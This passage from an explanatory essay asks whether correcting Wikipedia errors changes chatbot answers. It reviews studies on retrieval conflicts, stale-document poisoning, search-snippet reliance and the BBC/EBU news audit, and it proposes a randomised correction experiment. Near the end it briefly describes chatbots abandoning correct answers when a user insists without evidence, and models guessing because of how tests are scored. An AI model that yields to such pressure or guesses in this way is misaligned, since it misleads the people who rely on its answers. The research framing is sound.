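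This plan could achieve things that a contract can't. A public developer could publish exactly which articles it trained on, link every answer to its sources and show editors which answers users had disputed. Its owners could write those duties into its rules without a court ruling.

A public chatbot would also have to attract users. Tarkowski and Valdelli themselves observe that many readers prefer an easy answer to a verified one, so a public chatbot that was slower or less capable than the commercial ones would be at a disadvantage. Public ownership also would not correct mistakes in the articles.

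A government that mainly wants more truthful answers may do better to start by paying people to check reference articles than by paying for another model. At $30 an hour and five minutes per claim, $1 million would cover about 400,000 claims. Volunteers could correct the errors, and both public and commercial models could then use the corrected articles.

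## Carrying corrections into models and testing the effect

Correcting Wikipedia makes chatbots more truthful only if the corrections change the answers chatbots give. When an editor corrects a railway station's opening date from 1878 to 1887, the article changes at once. But the old date can remain for days or weeks in a search company's stored copy, and for months or years on websites that copied the article, in models trained on older text, and in the answer keys of tests.

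A company that pays for Wikimedia's live feed can learn of an edit almost immediately, while one that relies on a crawler has to guess when to fetch the page again.

To avoid waiting for retraining, researchers have tried changing single facts in a model's weights, the internal numbers that hold what it learned, but this can make the model wrong about other facts. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports that after such changes, models gave wrong answers about some connected facts they had previously got right, even five links away. If a station is linked to its railway line, and the line to the company that built it, the company is two links away from the station.

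Models also know less about recent facts. *WikiBigEdit* (2025), a test made from real changes to Wikidata, found that five older models did notably worse on facts newer than their training data. For now, corrections can reach users quickly only through retrieval.

### When a page contradicts what the model learned

When a model is given only one page, it usually follows that page even if it contradicts what the model learned in training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions, such as who directed a film, and put a sentence giving a different answer before each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When these models answered from memory before seeing the sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

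The models followed the sentence less often on famous subjects. In this second set-up, Llama 4 Maverick followed it 84.6% of the time for the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia readers, but only 53.8% for those with the most. A model should therefore readily accept a correction to an obscure station's date. But the sentences in this experiment were all false, so the results also show how easily vandalism would mislead it.

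Outdated pages can also turn a model's correct answers into wrong ones. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), this happened to 30% of answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model, even though nobody had told the models to trust the page.

A real search returns several pages that may disagree. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on difficult questions about changing facts. The best, GPT-5.4, got 48.6% right without search and 70.1% with it. To explain the remaining failures, the researchers ran each question again with only the pages that contained the answer, and then with the other search results added. Many failures appeared only after the other results were added, so the leading models had more trouble choosing between pages than finding the right one.

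Choosing the newest page doesn't solve this. Hu and colleagues give the example of a 2026 page saying that Taylor Swift has the most Album of the Year wins among artists. That page doesn't answer the question of who has won most often overall, because sound engineers win the award too.

Most of this research concerns facts that changed, such as who runs a company. A corrected error is probably harder for a model, because 1878 was never right and a travel site may have copied it only last month. The false page could be newer than the article's correction, so its date would not show that it is wrong.

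Editors may be able to help by explaining the discrepancy in the article, for example with a note that some websites give 1878 but the railway's published history gives 1887. No study has tested such notes, but *Stale-Document Poisoning* reports an encouraging result. The models adapted only modestly when the researchers left the old evidence unchanged and varied only the date for which the models had to answer. But when the researchers told them explicitly when the old evidence stopped applying, the larger models switched to the right answer almost every time.

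### Answers from search snippets

A model can also miss a correction because it never opens the corrected page. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended. With its normal web search, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, answered 93.5% of plain questions correctly. But in 53.6% of the episodes where it searched, it opened no page and relied on the short extracts in the search results.

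In August 2026 they asked it whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It searched once, received 18 results, opened none and said yes, citing an old article on PayPal's own website. Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier.

The researchers then gave several models identical search results. Answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model had opened no page, and 1.3% when it had opened a page and cited it. This comparison doesn't prove that opening pages helps, because models may open pages more often for some kinds of question. A direct test on sports claims is more convincing. Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the researchers gave it the Wikipedia page. The much smaller Qwen3 8B still accepted 8 of 49 claims when given the page, down from 16.

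When the models gave an outdated answer with a source, 27 of 33 citations led to a page that contradicted the answer. For up-to-date answers, 6 of 694 citations did. Few readers click on citations, but one who did would usually have noticed the outdated answer.

### How faithfully chatbots represent the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a much broader study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 standard questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. They found significant problems with sourcing in 31% of answers and with accuracy in 20%.

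Gemini raised the sourcing figure a great deal, with significant problems in 72% of its answers compared with an average of 18% for the other three chatbots. The questions may explain some of this, since they asked the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Gemini often responded by writing "according to" the broadcaster and then linking to something else or to nothing. The graders also had a stake in the result, because they were judging how AI companies treated their own employers' work.

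Some errors are hard to dispute. When asked in Dutch who the pope was, Copilot named Francis and added that he had died on 21 April 2025, citing his page on the Dutch Wikipedia. Copilot gave the wrong answer even though it evidently had the information that he had died.

BBC/EBU also compared the BBC's results with those from a round about six months earlier. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. If we treat the answers as independent, the 95% interval for that fall is about 6 to 22 percentage points, so the fall is probably real. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but the interval runs from a 1-point rise to a 13-point fall, so this change could be due to chance. The chatbots have changed a lot since 2025.

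In a more recent check, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded their answers to 22 of them. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But chatbots sometimes gave old information as current, or described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

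### What developers can do

The cheapest improvement is probably to make chatbots open the reference page before answering questions about facts that may have changed. Walters and colleagues found that repeating the full question after each page the model opened fixed 41 of 157 failures on one task. Both measures make answers slower and more expensive, so a company might limit them to questions about dates, office-holders, prices, laws and medicine.

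Developers should also publish which copy of Wikipedia they trained on. If a company states that it used the English edition of 1 March 2026, outsiders can tell that a correction from 15 March isn't in that copy. The company can then use Wikipedia's edit history to list the articles that have changed substantially since 1 March, and have the chatbot look those up instead of answering from memory.

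The newest revision may contain vandalism that nobody has noticed, so it isn't always the best one to use. The German edition marks revisions that an experienced editor has checked for obvious damage, and a developer could prefer those. For other editions, the developer could wait a day before accepting an edit from a new account. Waiting also delays good corrections, so it suits less urgent facts, such as a station's opening date, better than news, such as a pope's death.

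A source link is useful only if it leads to the page that supplied the fact. For Wikipedia, the link should go to the exact revision, since the article may change before somebody checks it. If two sources disagree, the chatbot should give both dates and say where each comes from.

Chatbots rarely admit that they don't know. In the BBC/EBU study, they declined to answer only 0.5% of questions. OpenAI researchers have blamed the way developers test models. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer loses a point instead, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average, and admitting ignorance is better.

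If companies pass users' complaints on to editors, each report should include the article, the revision, the disputed sentence and, if possible, a source. Companies would have to sort the reports first, because 10,000 a week at five minutes each would take volunteers more than 800 hours.

### Wikidata's services for AI developers

Wikidata is easier than an article for software to use correctly because it stores each fact separately. A company's entry can give each chief executive's start and end dates. Editors can also keep a wrong statement on record and mark it as deprecated, which would suit the station's false date. A developer who copies the statements without these dates and marks loses the information needed to settle the conflict.

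Finding the right Wikidata entry used to require exact names or a specialised query language. The Wikidata Embedding Project, which Wikimedia Deutschland launched in 2025 with the companies DataStax and Jina AI, lets software search by meaning. It represents each entry as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that entries with similar meanings have similar numbers. It converts the question the same way and returns the entries whose numbers are closest. A search for when trains first stopped at a station can then return the right entry even if Wikidata calls this the "date of official opening".

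An embedding doesn't change when an editor corrects the entry. This does little harm if the chatbot uses the embedding only to find the entry and then reads the live version. If the chatbot reads text stored alongside the embedding, it may get the uncorrected text until somebody rebuilds the collection.

There is little public evidence of how much AI companies use the project, or whether it has made their answers more accurate. The customer list of Wikimedia's paid service is better evidence of demand, but a company can receive every correction within seconds and its chatbot may still answer without opening the corrected page. Finding out whether corrections change the answers therefore requires testing the chatbots with questions about the corrected facts.

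### An experiment with chemistry articles

The best precedent for such a test is an experiment on scientists. *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (Thompson and Hanley, 2017) tested whether Wikipedia influences research or only reflects it. Comparing existing articles with later papers couldn't answer this question, because a major discovery leads to both a Wikipedia article and more papers.

The researchers had PhD students write 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked. They grouped the articles by author, branch of chemistry and type of topic, and randomly chose about half of each group to upload, nearly all in January 2015. They kept the rest offline until the experiment ended. They compared the wording of all the articles with that of chemistry papers from before and after the upload, giving more weight to rare words.

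The average paper scored about 1.5% for similarity to one of these articles, on a scale where identical texts score 100%. Over the following months, as chemists moved on to other subjects, papers' similarity to the unpublished articles fell by 0.026 percentage points. Relative to that decline, similarity to the uploaded articles rose by 0.033 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.013 to 0.053.

That figure looks small because it is an average over every paper, most of which had nothing to do with the topic. Thompson and Hanley estimated very roughly that each article had influenced about 250 papers to some extent. The experiment measured wording, so it can't show whether the papers became more accurate.

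They also wrote 45 articles on econometrics, but the chemistry articles got more than thirty times as many views, and the econometrics experiment was too weak to detect an effect. A test of corrections could fail in the same way if it used facts that chatbots never look up.

### A test with 400 known errors

Editors could run a similar experiment on corrections. They would start with a backlog of 400 confirmed errors, perhaps from audits or software that finds contradictions between articles. For each error, they would write a question and establish the right answer from sources outside Wikipedia. They would first ask the chatbots these questions to see how often each was already right. Then they would correct 200 errors chosen at random, wait four weeks, ask the questions again and correct the rest.

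Suppose the chatbots with search get 45% of answers wrong on corrected items and 60% on the others. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 200 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 200), or 4.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 25 points. This would be good evidence that corrections help, but it would give only a rough estimate of how much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 55%, the editors would need more than 3,000 errors.

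Asking each question ten times would make the result for each item steadier, but the sample would still be 400 errors, not 4,000. Thompson and Hanley had more than 850,000 pairs of articles and papers, but they accounted for all the pairs involving the same 43 articles.

The editors should ask every question with search switched on and again with it off.

| Model | Expected effect of the corrections | What another result might mean |
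|---|---|---|
| With search | Fewer wrong answers | If there is no effect, the corrections aren't arriving or the model isn't using them |
| Without search, trained before the corrections | None | If there is a difference, the two halves differed by chance or there is a mistake in the test |
| Without search, trained on a copy from the four weeks | Perhaps slightly fewer wrong answers | If there is no effect, the model may have seen the corrected facts too few times |

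Models trained on a copy from those four weeks may be hard to find. A company that copies Wikipedia later will get all 400 corrections, leaving no uncorrected half for comparison. The editors should therefore save a copy of Wikipedia just before they correct the second half, so that researchers can train a small open model on it.

In this example, chatbots would still be wrong about 45% of the corrected items. The editors could ask the chatbots about those items again with the corrected article in the prompt, much as Hu and colleagues did with their own questions. If nearly all the answers were then right, the companies would need to fetch newer pages or open them more often. If most were still wrong, the companies would need to improve how the models use what they read.

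Refusals need a separate count because a chatbot could otherwise seem more truthful just by declining to answer more often. If a chatbot answers 90 of 200 questions wrong and 80 right, and declines to answer 30, its error rate is 45% of all questions but 53% of those it answered.

Before testing, someone should also check that the test's answer key is still correct. Hu and colleagues examined faulty answer keys in existing tests and found that 76% of the faults arose because the facts had changed.

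The Wikimedia Foundation could use the same design to test whether paid audits help, by auditing a random half of a set of articles and asking chatbots questions about all of them. The effect would probably be smaller than 15 points, because most of the questions would be about facts that were already right.

### When a correction affects the other half

The comparison is less clear if correcting one item leads editors to change others. An editor who sees the new date for one station may check the next station on the line and fix that too. The uncorrected half then improves, and the corrections seem less effective than they are.

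If editors fix 40 of the 200 uncorrected items during the four weeks, 80% of that half remains uncorrected. A measured difference of 15 points would then imply an effect of about 19 points (15/0.8), assuming those 40 corrections worked as well as the others. The main analysis should still count the 40 items in the uncorrected half, because leaving out the items editors chose to fix would undo the randomisation. Thompson and Hanley followed the same rule when Wikipedia's editors rejected some of their articles or merged them into other pages.

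Randomising whole groups, such as all the stations on a line, limits spillover better but loses some precision. With four errors in each group and a correlation of 0.2 between them, 400 errors provide only as much information as 250 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 3 to 27 points.

### Leaving errors in place on purpose

Thompson and Hanley held back new articles, which left Wikipedia no worse than before. Knowingly leaving 200 errors in place for four weeks is harder to justify. The best defence is that volunteers can't correct a large backlog at once, so some errors have to wait anyway, and correcting them in random order is as fair as any other order.

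That defence doesn't cover errors that could hurt someone. Editors should immediately correct wrong drug doses, false accusations against living people and similar mistakes, and the researchers should leave these out of the test. The researchers should never add an error, and they should ask the edition's editors for approval beforehand. Anyone who finds one of the 400 errors must be free to fix it. If the editors have time to correct all 400 straight away, they should do so, and the researchers should test something else.

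### What a right answer doesn't reveal

This test measures truthfulness, not honesty, so it can't show whether a chatbot that answers 1878 represents the right date internally.

Walters and colleagues examined the internal calculations of three open models to find out why they sometimes gave an outdated answer even when they had been given the correct one. They asked each model which club a footballer played for, and gave it a list of facts naming his old club along with his current Wikipedia page, which named the new one. They then estimated how strongly the model favoured each club at every layer, or stage of its calculation. Two of the models, when they answered wrongly, had favoured the new club for some layers before switching to the old one in the final layers.

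The result shows only that the Wikipedia page had influenced the calculation, not that the models knew the right answer and gave the wrong one. The prompt had also presented the old club as something the model knew, so the model had two conflicting statements to choose from. The researchers didn't change anything inside the models to test what caused the switch.

A simpler check for dishonesty is to ask each question twice, once neutrally and once as a user who insists on the old date without evidence. Suppose a chatbot gets 110 of the 200 corrected items right when asked neutrally, but only 80 when the user insists. It can evidently produce the right answer to the other 30, so correcting more articles won't fix those errors. The developer has to train the model to keep its correct answer when a user disagrees without evidence.
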